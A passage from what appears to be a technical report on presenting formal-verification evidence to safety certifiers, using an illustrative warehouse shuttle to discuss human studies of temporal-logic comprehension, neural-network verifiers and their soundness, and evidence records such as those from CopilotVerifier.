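Greenman and colleagues found that the most common mistake people made when translating English into LTL was leaving out "always". Their project began at a research talk, where a roboticist introducing LTL made an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the first of four rounds, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions and answered each other's. The researchers then gave the most revealing questions to three further groups and found the following shares of wrong answers.

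| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people get ordinary requirements wrong, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already confused people. Still, the formulas were short, and researchers who had experience with the logic got more than a quarter of their translations from English wrong. Reading formulas was easier than writing them, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 researchers confused U with W when translating formulas into English. A reviewer who makes this mistake can't tell whether a requirement means the shuttle must eventually stop.

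Besides translating a requirement, a reviewer has to judge whether a system that meets it will do what people want, which engineers call validation. Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults on this kind of judgment, most of them volunteers from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. Thirteen rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with an STL specification that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game and, if not, whether no plan could satisfy it or some plans that did would lose.

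The participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. On average they answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. They had some trouble with the symbols, but the symbols were evidently not the only difficulty.

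Participants usually recognized a valid specification, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without considering the other plans the specification allowed. A certifier who accepts the requirement because they can imagine one safe approach by the shuttle would be making the same mistake.

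Participants who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were also very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. The group had only 13 people, so the finding needs replication, but it is a reason not to treat a specialist's confidence as proof that a formula expresses the intended requirement.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgements by having them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Two groups had to justify their answers by drawing routes. They needed three routes that obeyed the specification and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups,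 a runtime monitor checked that the routes obeyed the specification. A third group answered without having to draw routes.

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Participants who drew routes with feedback averaged 67 per cent, those who drew them without feedback 66 per cent, and the control group 62 per cent. These differences were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Overall accuracy was higher than in the earlier experiment, but this does not show progress because the game and the number of possible answers had changed. Hurley and colleagues also did not find that accuracy depended significantly on whether the specification was valid, so it is unclear how general the bias towards acceptance is.

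The routes that participants drew as examples could mislead them. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the specification. But when the specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed the losing routes that the rules allowed. One participant took a more productive approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software generate routes that only just satisfy the specification. For the shuttle, this would mean showing a reviewer the closest stop that the requirement still permits, as well as a comfortable one.

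### Explained counterexamples and proofs

When a verification attempt fails, the tool's counterexample can contain dozens of variables over several states, and the engineer has to work out which ones matter. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results*, tested software for this at the engineering company Bosch. It names the conflicting requirements in structured English, marks the state where the error occurs, and gives the actual and expected values of the variable concerned. For the shuttle's trace, such an explanation might read: "At 0.2 s the estimate was 14.4 m. The filter was expected to command full braking but did not."

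Thirteen engineers with some background in formal methods worked first with a model checker's raw output for an airbag system, and then with an explained counterexample for a power-steering system. The number who could say why the requirements conflicted rose from four with the raw output to 11 with the explanation, and the number who could propose a correct repair rose from four to nine. The number who identified all the conflicting requirements also rose from four to nine, and the other four identified some with the explanation, but this is a weaker measure of the software's benefit because the explanation lists those requirements.

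The experiment had no control group, and everyone saw the explained version second, after some practice. Two other factors worked against the explanation. Most participants considered the power-steering system difficult and the airbag system easy, and the researchers had already highlighted the conflicting requirements in the raw output. The results are encouraging, but a study of 13 people using two different systems can't show how much of the improvement came from the software.

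In a separate survey of 41 Bosch engineers, 23 said that easier notation would definitely increase the use of formal methods. One respondent said that it might be hard, at the end of the process, to present the safety case to an outside certification authority that lacks expertise in formal verification. Another doubted that notation was the real obstacle, arguing that anyone who can specify a formal model can also manage the notation.

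Readers have had less success with formal proofs. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies on proofs in description logic, which people use to define concepts and draw conclusions about them, for example in medical vocabularies. In one study, participants rated shorter proofs as easier. In another, the 173 participants tended to prefer proofs drawn as trees to proofs written as text. Neither format led to better answers, but the questions were so hard that the average score was 2.36 out of 12, which left little room for a difference to show.

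The questions in a follow-up study were too easy to show whether explanations helped. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) asked 63 computer-science students to judge which statements follow from a set of definitions. Some students saw a counterexample, some saw additional statements that would make the conclusion follow, and some saw no explanation. All three groups averaged about 21 out of 24, scores that left little room for explanations to improve them. In later interviews with 18 people who edit such definitions, 15 preferred counterexamples to no help. Such preferences can help a team decide how to present a proof, but they do not show that readers understand it.

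### How far this applies to certifiers

None of these studies aimed to recruit certifiers. Most participants were students, researchers or members of the public, and most of the tasks were games or classroom exercises. A certifier has weeks instead of minutes, can ask questions and call in a specialist, and has a professional duty to look for faults. Siu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about how well people would validate real robots. They point to earlier experiments in which years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers or compliance officers, whose jobs involve looking for loopholes, would do better than logicians, but they did not test this.

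People in the game also did by eye what a tool often does better. In capture the flag, "the blue team wins" has an exact definition, so software could have searched for a losing plan. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this, but use winning as a substitute for human intentions that are hard to define. Much of the shuttle's safety claim does have an exact definition. The certifier doesn't need to imagine every approach that the filter's requirement allows, because the proof shows that meeting the requirement keeps the clearance above 2 m. People still have to judge whether 2 m is enough, whether the assumptions suit the yard and whether the formulas express what the engineers meant.

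The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor predictor of how a certifier would score. The types of error are a better guide, because certifiers can also misread "until" or be satisfied with one good example, and even the people who knew most about formal methods made such errors. A developer that describes its evidence as readable should be able to report who has read it and what they got right.

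### Does formal logic shrink the audience?

Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, objects to a more ambitious use of logic, formalising the safety argument itself. He accepts that engineers can sometimes prove that source code correctly implements a formal specification. But he finds it unclear whether formalising the argument improves it or is worth the effort, and warns that doing so might limit the audience to people who can read formal logic. For the shuttle, that could exclude the yard foreman, who knows that one corner stays icy until noon and could spot an omission that a logician would not find from the formulas alone.

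One reply is that a safety case can keep its argument in English and use formulas only for the few claims that a tool has to check. The foreman can then read the argument, including the assumption that the shuttle brakes on dry concrete. Formalising these claims can also make the English more complete. For example, the stopping distance cannot be proved without a condition on the first estimate. An author writing only in prose could easily forget this condition, and a reader might never notice the omission.

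Even with this reply, someone still has to check that the English and the formula agree, and few people can do that, so it makes sense to divide the work. Someone who knows the yard checks the English requirement and decides which traces are acceptable. A specialist in formal methods then checks the formula against the requirement and those decisions. The evidence record names both people and states what each checked. The English has to be a sentence that the person who knows the yard might have written, because the text format in Siu's experiment, which translated the formulas symbol by symbol, worked no better than the raw formulas.

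### A comprehension test for the team's own evidence

A team can find out whether its evidence is interpretable with a small experiment. The readers should resemble the people who will have to accept the safety case, such as assessors from another project, and should have had no part in producing the evidence. Each reader gets the evidence record in the form that the certifier will see and answers three questions in writing:

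1. What does this result show?
2. What has to be true for it to apply to the shuttle?
3. What could happen in the yard that would prove it wrong?

The team writes model answers beforehand and decides which omissions count as errors. For the stopping distance, an answer to the second question should fail if it leaves out the 1.5 m limit on the camera's error.

Next, the readers say whether each of the invented runs below refutes the filter's requirement, the claim about the stopping distance, or neither.

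| Run | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The camera reads 3 m too high. The filter brakes at the first estimate of 14.5 m or less and holds the command, and the shuttle stops 0.5 m from a pallet. | Neither, because the assumption about the camera's error failed |
| An estimate rises from 14.3 m to 14.8 m and the filter releases the brakes for one cycle while the shuttle is moving. The shuttle stops 2.4 m from the pallet. | The filter's requirement |
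| All four assumptions hold and the filter works as required, but the shuttle stops 1.6 m from the pallet. | The claim about the stopping distance |
| The camera reads 1.5 m too low, and the shuttle stops 6 m from the pallet. | Neither, because the shuttle merely braked early |

The first run will probably be the most informative. A reader who says it refutes the stopping claim has mistaken the proof for a guarantee about the real camera.

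Some readers should receive a record with a deliberate fault, such as a formula missing its G operator or a summary that omits an assumption. The team tells everyone in advance that some records are faulty, and withdraws those records afterwards. It counts correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, because a reader who approves everything could otherwise score well. The team also asks readers how sure they are of each answer, to see whether more confident answers are more often correct.

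Drawing on their own difficulties, Borgwardt and colleagues recommend a pilot to find questions that are too easy or too hard, and they prefer supervised sessions to online questionnaires. They also learned from interviews that people could pass one of their comprehension tests by following the wording of the text, without looking at the proof. The team can guard against this by giving the questions to a few people who have not seen the record. If these people do as well as those who have seen it, the questions need replacing.

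A small test can reveal bad wording more easily than it can show that wording is good. Suppose eight readers, chosen at random from the intended group, all answer a question correctly. The lower 95 per cent confidence bound on the share of such readers who would answer correctly is then 0.05^(1/8), or about 69 per cent. To raise the bound to 90 per cent, 29 readers would all have to answer correctly. But if three of the eight take the proof for a guarantee about the camera, the team knows which sentence to rewrite. It should then test the new version on people who have not seen the old one.

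## Verifying a neural network and reporting the result

A network verifier can prove a limit on the output of the shuttle's camera network for a whole set of images that an engineer has described exactly, such as all slightly altered versions of one photograph. Nobody can prove that the network keeps to its 1.5 m limit in every scene in the yard.

### What a network verifier returns

Given a set of inputs and a condition on the output, a network verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. When it returns no answer, it has usually run out of time or failed to calculate tight enough bounds.

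Many tools print "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a counterexample. In the standard file format, the user has to describe a counterexample, so "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, means that no input fits the description. A certifier who doesn't know this could easily mistake "unsat" for a failure.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness matters far more for a safety case. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, but it would also approve networks whose counterexamples are hard to find. A sound but incomplete verifier only fails to confirm some true properties.

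### A worked example with two units

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which compute a function ReLU(*z*) that equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The following network, invented for illustration, has two such units. The input *x* is a change in the brightness of one photograph, from −1 (the darkest permitted version) to 1 (the brightest). The output *y* is the resulting change in the distance estimate, in metres.

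*a* = ReLU(*x*)

*b* = ReLU(2*x* − 1)

*y* = 0.5*a* − 0.5*b*

The engineer wants to know whether *y* ≤ 0.3 for every permitted *x*. She learns little from trying the darkest, the original and the brightest versions, because *y* is 0 for all three.

**Intervals.** The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *a* lies between 0 and 1. The value 2*x* − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so *b* also lies between 0 and 1. The largest *y* that these limits allow is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is too high to prove the property. This calculation combines *a* = 1 with *b* = 0, which no single *x* can produce.

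**Linear bounds.** A better method keeps *x* in the formulas and encloses each unit between straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2. For the other unit, any line through zero with a slope from 0 to 1 stays on or below ReLU, and a slope of 0.25 gives *b* ≥ 0.25(2*x* − 1). Then

*y* ≤ 0.5 × (*x* + 1)/2 − 0.5 × 0.25(2*x* − 1) = 0.375.

The terms with *x* cancel. The bound is tighter but still above 0.3, and no other slope improves it.

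**Case splitting.** The verifier now splits the problem at *x* = 0.5, where the second unit switches on.

- If *x* ≤ 0.5, then *b* = 0 and *a* is at most 0.5, so *y* ≤ 0.25.
- If *x* ≥ 0.5, then *a* = *x* and *b* = 2*x* − 1, so *y* = 0.5 − 0.5*x* ≤ 0.25.

The two cases cover every permitted *x*, so the verifier has proved that *y* ≤ 0.3. If the engineer had asked for *y* ≤ 0.2, the verifier could have returned *x* = 0.5 as a counterexample, because *y* is 0.25 there.

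Each unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical tools use a strategy called branch and bound, which splits only where the bounds are too loose and drops a case as soon as its bound is good enough. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately left out splitting and used only linear bounds and a search for counterexamples. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164.

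### Local robustness

For a photograph, the usual input set contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. Local robustness of the shuttle's camera network *f* at a photograph *x*₀ then means:

for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ δ

‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single value, and δ is the permitted change in the estimate. For image classifiers, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses the condition *f*ᵧ(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*) > 0, where *f*ᵧ is the network's score for the correct class and *f*ᵢ is its score for any other class.

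Local robustness does not establish accuracy. If the team measured the true distance *d* when it took the photograph, it can instead verify that *f*(*x*) ≤ *d* + 1.5, which requires the estimate to be acceptable for the original photograph and every altered version.

Such sets contain a huge number of inputs but cover only very small changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the set contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. No test campaign could try them all. Yet they all look like the same photograph to a person, and rain on the lens would produce an image far outside the set.

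### Reporting 500 verification runs

Suppose the shuttle's maker randomly samples 500 images from the operating conditions, each with a measured distance. The verifier has ten minutes per image to prove that no permitted change makes the network overestimate the distance by more than 1.5 m. All numbers are illustrative.

| Result | Images | What the result establishes | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|---|
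| Proved | 460 | No image in the set makes the network read more than 1.5 m too high | Records the network, the tool and its settings |
| Counterexample | 15 | At least one image in the set does | Runs it on the shuttle's own software and measures the error |
| Time-out | 25 | Nothing | Allows more time, or counts the image as not proved |

A report might shorten this to "92% verified", which a reader could take for a 92 per cent chance that the shuttle is safe. The percentage is the share of images proved, whereas the stopping proof applies only if every estimate in an approach is within the limit. If each approach had 20 images with independent results, about 19 per cent of approaches (0.92²⁰) would consist entirely of proved images. Successive images resemble each other, so the real share would probably be higher, but it can't be calculated from the 92 per cent alone.

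The figure could also make the network look worse than it is. A counterexample is an altered image that the camera may never produce, and the network may have read all 500 original photographs correctly. The 25 images that timed out might also all satisfy the condition, which would raise the true share in the sample to 97 per cent. The team still shouldn't leave the time-outs out of the calculation. Dividing 460 by the 475 images with an answer also gives about 97 per cent, but readers wouldn't see the cases that were hardest for the tool.

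With 460 proofs in 500 images, the binomial distribution gives a one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound of about 0.90. The bound applies to the share of images, among all those the team could have drawn, for which the same verifier with the same settings would return "proved". If the verifier is sound, at least that share of images satisfies the condition. The bound is valid only if the images were drawn independently and at random, so 500 successive frames from a few approaches would not support it.

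A clearer summary for the safety case would be:

*We drew 500 images at random from the operating conditions. For 460 of them, the verifier proved that no change of up to ε in any pixel makes network version 3.2 read more than 1.5 m above the measured distance. It found counterexamples for 15 and reached its ten-minute limit on 25.*

### Two applications from aviation

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and researchers have used its networks as a test case since at least 2017. Each of its 45 networks has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. A network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and scores each of five possible turn advisories. The engineers can therefore state a property for a whole region of flight situations, which the shuttle's team can't do with pixels.

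The original verification runs covered ten properties and took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools solved every one, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a case where the network violates the property, so a report that listed only the proofs would omit the most important findings.

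In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The estimates help ground staff plan maintenance. EASA concludes that formal methods, supported by statistics, can provide evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its certification objectives. The report recommends no particular tool, and EASA says the tools need further development before they can handle larger applications.

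Collins Aerospace also submitted three networks for estimating remaining useful life to VNN-COMP. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 sensor values as input. Some properties limit how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 of these values change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others concern whether the estimate rises or falls, or require it to stay in an expected range whenever the inputs are in given ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and refuting it in 17.

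### What the tools can handle in 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 groups of problems. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 groups (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The groups that involve images are the most relevant to the shuttle.

| Task | Size | Best result of a single tool |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 proved |
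| Classifying photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million parameters | 139 proved and 39 refuted, out of 200 |
| Finding objects (simplified YOLO) | Images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| Recognising traffic signs with binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | None proved and 36 refuted, out of 45 |
| Estimating distance in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | 8 proved and 12 refuted, out of 21 |

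The largest network was among those with a perfect score, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel. In another group of problems, on indoor robots, two of the best tools solved 99 of 100, but the permitted camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A certifier who sees a high percentage should first ask how large the input sets were.

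Verification can be difficult even for networks trained to make it easier. One such network classified 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 60 per cent. It timed out on 14 per cent, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The proposers of some groups of problems had also removed those that a basic method could solve, so the shuttle's maker can't predict its own results from these percentages.

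The distance task comes closest to what the shuttle needs. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle from a given distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats them as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the given distance. The check covers a range of distances and scenes instead of small changes to one photograph. However, it replaces the camera and the world with a trained generator, whose images are at most 64 by 64 pixels. Before relying on such a proof, the shuttle's maker would have to show that the generator can produce everything that matters in the yard, including pallets in low sun.

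### How a "proved" result can be wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is much harder to check, and verifiers are complicated programs with faults of their own.

In VNN-COMP 2023, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a group on vision transformers, a type of image network. Zhou and colleagues write that the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No other entrant had found a counterexample that would have exposed it. In the 2026 competition, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision-transformer group, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Again no tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may all be correct, but the competition offers no way to tell. The group's proposers had removed most problems that had counterexamples, and they warn that the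 group may not reveal unsound tools.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built problems with known counterexamples. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct answers at nearby ones, so that the usual search methods would miss the errors. The networks contain 206 of these counterexamples, and any tool that reports a proof for one of these problems must have a fault. The problems exposed faults in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A tool that passes may still have faults that these problems don't trigger.

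Some tools also print "unsat" for results weaker than a proof. SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, does so after sampling inputs and searching for the extreme outputs. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". An evidence record should therefore name the method as well as the tool, because a reader can't tell from "unsat" alone whether the tool produced a proof or only searched thoroughly.

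A verifier without faults can still prove the property for a network slightly different from the one that runs on the shuttle. Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round each result to a limited number of digits. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this difference to find inputs that violated robustness properties that a complete verifier had proved.

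Szász and colleagues show how much a network's behaviour can change with the precision of its arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. They hid a sum of this kind in a network that recognises handwritten digits and used it to trigger wrong answers. The network's accuracy was 98.11 per cent in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed the sabotage when it took effect at a different precision from the one the verifier used.

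The order in which numbers are added can also change a result, and that order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. In another sabotaged network, processing ten images at a time instead of one on the same graphics processor raised accuracy from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent. All the verifiers detected this fault, but they missed a version in which fewer orders of addition reveal it.

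These networks were built deliberately as attacks, whereas in an ordinary network rounding usually changes the output only slightly, so it matters most when the output is close to the limit. If the shuttle's maker could show that rounding never moves an estimate by more than 0.01 m (an illustrative figure), it could prove a limit of 1.49 m and rely on 1.5 m. Szász and colleagues suggest running the network in a fixed environment and having the verifier follow the same precision, rounding and order of operations, which would make ordinary bound propagation sound for the network in use. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is easier to bound.

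Rounding can also affect counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues rerun each one with fixed versions of the software, but note that the result for a case very close to the limit may still differ between computers. The shuttle's team should therefore rerun its 15 counterexamples on the shuttle's own computer.

### Proof certificates and independent checkers

A verifier can write a proof certificate, a record of its proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, the certificate could list the cases *x* ≤ 0.5 and *x* ≥ 0.5, with the inequalities that give *y* ≤ 0.25 in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every permitted *x* and that the arithmetic is right. It wouldn't have to work out where to split the range of *x*, which is the hard part of verification.

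With a certificate, the certifier no longer has to trust the program that found the proof. This could matter more as people start using AI to write verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, took two months to build with an AI coding tool. The competition recorded no incorrect results for it, but a certifier would struggle to assess such a program by reading its code or questioning its developers.

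Isac and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to produce proofs and wrote a first checker for them in C++. Because a checker can also have faults, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposes writing one in Imandra, a system for programming and proving in the same language. Imandra uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't affect the check. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents the finished program, Imarabou, and a formal proof that its core is correct. Whether the whole implementation can be proved correct remains an open question.

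This assurance takes extra computing time. The verifier has to record its steps, and a proof with a million cases leaves a million sets of inequalities to check. Exact arithmetic adds more time because the numbers can grow very long. According to the 2023 paper, greater reliability usually means less scalability, and the paper's checker offers several modes that balance the two differently.

Certificates are also far from standard. Zhou and colleagues note that producing proofs is tied to a particular verifier, so the method can't be used to test most others. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

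A valid certificate can still prove the wrong property. The first version of the competition's file format had no precise grammar, so each tool interpreted it slightly differently. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it, which makes such differences less likely. But no checker can determine whether the engineer chose a sensible ε or measured the distance *d* correctly.

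Imarabou uses exact arithmetic, so it can confirm that a proof holds for the network as a function of real numbers. The shuttle's own computer rounds its results, so the maker still has to show how far the computer's estimates can differ from that function.

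## Recording a proof as evidence in the safety case

Suppose a tool has proved that the shuttle's braking filter meets its formal requirement. The certifier will read an evidence record and will probably never run the tool, so the record has to contain enough for them to work out what the proof covers and what it relies on.

### What goes into the record

The record gives the claim twice, in words and as a formula. Most readers can check only the words and the tool checks only the formula, so the record also has to connect each symbol to the machine. In the filter's formula, *s* is meant to represent that the shuttle is stationary, but the filter receives only a standstill signal from the wheel sensors. If the wheels lock and the shuttle slides, the signal comes on while the shuttle is moving. A filter that then releases the brakes still satisfies the formula. Readers can notice this only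 if the record defines *s* as the signal.

The record also identifies the exact version of the program. A version number alone is risky, because someone can edit a file and forget to change the number. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is safer because in practice any edit changes it.

Assumptions and limits need separate fields. An assumption is a condition that the proof uses, so the result no longer applies if the condition fails. A limit is a question that the proof does not answer even when every assumption holds. The filter's proof assumes that every estimate is an ordinary number. Calculations such as 0/0 produce a special value called "not a number", and testing whether this value is at most 14.5 always returns false. If a faulty camera program sent this value, the filter would let the shuttle drive on. The accuracy of the estimates is a limit,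 because the proof still holds if the camera reports 20 m for a pallet 10 m away.

The method and settings matter because a result reported as "proved" can cover only part of the system's behaviour. Some model checkers examine runs only up to a fixed number of steps. If each cycle takes 0.1 seconds, a limit of 100 cycles would cover only the first ten seconds of driving.

The outcome field records failures and time-outs as well as proofs. It should also record what the tool returned for a deliberately broken program, such as a filter that never brakes. If the tool returns "true" for that program, the formula is wrong.

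The trusted base lists everything the result depends on, so that the certifier can ask about each item. A proof certificate, like those for neural networks, would replace the proof tool on this list with a simpler checker. Instructions for rerunning the proof let an assessor repeat it without the author's help.

### The braking filter's record

In this record for the shuttle, all names and numbers are illustrative.

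| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in words | Whenever a distance estimate is 14.5 m or less, the filter commands full braking from that cycle until the wheel sensors signal standstill. |
| Claim as a formula | G(*c* ≤ 14.5 → (*b* W *s*)), where *c* is the latest estimate in metres, *b* the filter's full-braking command and *s* the standstill signal. The yard's safety manager approved the sentence and the example traces. A formal-methods engineer checked the formula against them. |
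| Version | Braking filter 2.4, with the hash of its source code |
| Assumptions | The filter runs once for every estimate. Every estimate is an ordinary number. No other program changes the filter's memory. |
| Method and settings | Induction over cycles, with no limit on their number. The tool uses 32-bit arithmetic, as the shuttle does, and analyses unoptimised code. |
| Outcome | The tool proved all 12 goals. For a copy of the filter that releases the brakes when the estimate rises above 14.5 m, it found a counterexample. |
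| Trusted base | The proof tool and its solver, the tool's model of the C language, the compiler and the shuttle's processor |
| Limits | The proof does not show that the estimates or the standstill signal are correct, that estimates arrive on time, or that the brakes work. |
| Rerunning | The project archive holds the script, the tool and the expected output. A run takes about four minutes on a laptop. |

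The proof uses induction, so it covers runs of any length. The tool proves that the filter starts in a correct state and that no single cycle can take it from a correct state to an incorrect one. This record supports only the claim about the filter. The stopping-distance proof needs a separate record with its own four assumptions.

A poor record of the same proof might read:

*Braking filter formally verified. Result: PASS. See attached log.*

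The reviewer can't tell from the record which requirement the tool checked. It might have been the faulty formula without its G, which is true even of a filter that never brakes. The record would look the same if the tool had covered only ten seconds of driving, or if the maker had since replaced version 2.4 with one that releases the brakes early. The record also omits the proof's assumption that the camera program never sends "not a number". The log may contain most of these facts, but the reviewer has to know the tool well to find them.

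### CopilotVerifier and its proof goals

Scott and colleagues had to deal with this problem when they built CopilotVerifier, which proves that the C code of a runtime monitor matches its specification. Engineers write the specification in Copilot, a language that represents each quantity as a stream of values, one per time step. The Copilot compiler generates the C code from this specification. NASA uses Copilot for experimental drones and rovers, among other things.

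The running example is a thermostat. It averages the last five temperature readings, calls one function to turn the heating on if the average is below 18 °C, and calls another to turn it off if the average is above 21 °C. The C version keeps the five readings in an array and overwrites the oldest at each step. At the start, all five are 19.5 °C. A new reading of 38.2 °C raises the average to 23.2 °C, so both versions should turn the heating off.

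CopilotVerifier proves that for every possible sequence of readings, the two versions call the same functions with the same values at every step. By default it also proves that the C code never performs an operation whose result the C language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. The proof resembles the induction for the braking filter. Five goals establish that the array initially matches the stream. The tool then assumes a match at an arbitrary step and proves that the match survives the next one, which takes 44 goals for the thermostat:

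- 10 goals establish that stored values are equal.
- 30 goals establish that the code never reads or writes outside the array.
- 4 goals establish that both versions call the heating functions at the same moments and with the same values.

An SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether a logical formula can be true, settles each goal.

After a successful run, the tool normally prints only a short summary with lines such as "Proved 14 of 14 total goals". For a safety case, the user can have it print every goal with a plain description, for example that a value in the stream equals the corresponding value in the array. Each description comes with the formula and the solver query, so a reader can trace the requirement to the solver's input.

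Scott and colleagues also draw a GSN diagram for the thermostat, with the general goals at the top and the proof goals below. Such a diagram can include the verifier's assumptions too. Their diagram is a sketch that shows only some of the goals, and they still plan to work with auditors to improve the formats and explanations. It remains unclear how much the descriptions help until somebody tests them with auditors. Thirty almost identical boxes about array bounds would probably not help, and a single box with a link to the list might be more useful to a certifier.

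Copilot's developers ran the tool on the examples in Copilot's test suite and found C code that read beyond the end of an array, code that would not compile, and operations that did not fit the types of their inputs. They have fixed all the faults. They also test with random inputs, but Scott and colleagues think such tests would probably have missed some of the memory faults, a few of which had long gone unnoticed.

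CopilotVerifier checks one translation at a time, so each new monitor needs its own proof. This suits an evidence record, which concerns one particular program. The tool took just under a year to build, while proving a whole compiler correct has tended to take several people several years.

### What CopilotVerifier relies on

The trusted base includes Clang, which compiles the C code into the form the verifier analyses, and Crucible, the library that models this form. Another tool based on Crucible has been run on many problems from a verification competition. The trusted base also includes a library that translates the meaning of the Copilot program into logic. Scott and colleagues say they have no robust test of this library beyond careful engineering and manual comparison with Copilot's interpreter. A complete record would also name the solver, which is Z3 unless the user chooses another.

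The functions that switch the heating are not part of the analysed code. The verifier assumes that they do not touch the monitor's memory, and whoever writes them has to ensure this. The same would apply to a function that a monitor on the shuttle calls to command full braking.

Users sometimes have to add assumptions. One example monitor adds 1 to a 32-bit integer, and the proof fails because the largest such integer would overflow. The user can declare that this value never occurs, and the verifier then accepts this without proof. In another example, an array index alternates between 1 and 0, so it is always valid, but the verifier can't prove this and the user again has to declare it. These declarations belong in the assumptions field, because a reader who sees only "all goals proved" would not know about them.

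How CopilotVerifier treats floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions, also affects what the proof means. By default, it assumes nothing about what each operation on them does, except that the same operation on the same numbers gives the same result. The results must therefore be equal if both versions apply the same operations to the same numbers in the same order. This reasoning is sound, but the proof can fail for harmless reasons, such as the compiler calculating 150/255 in advance when the Copilot version does not. Another mode follows the standard rounding rules, but it stops if the monitor uses a function such as sine.

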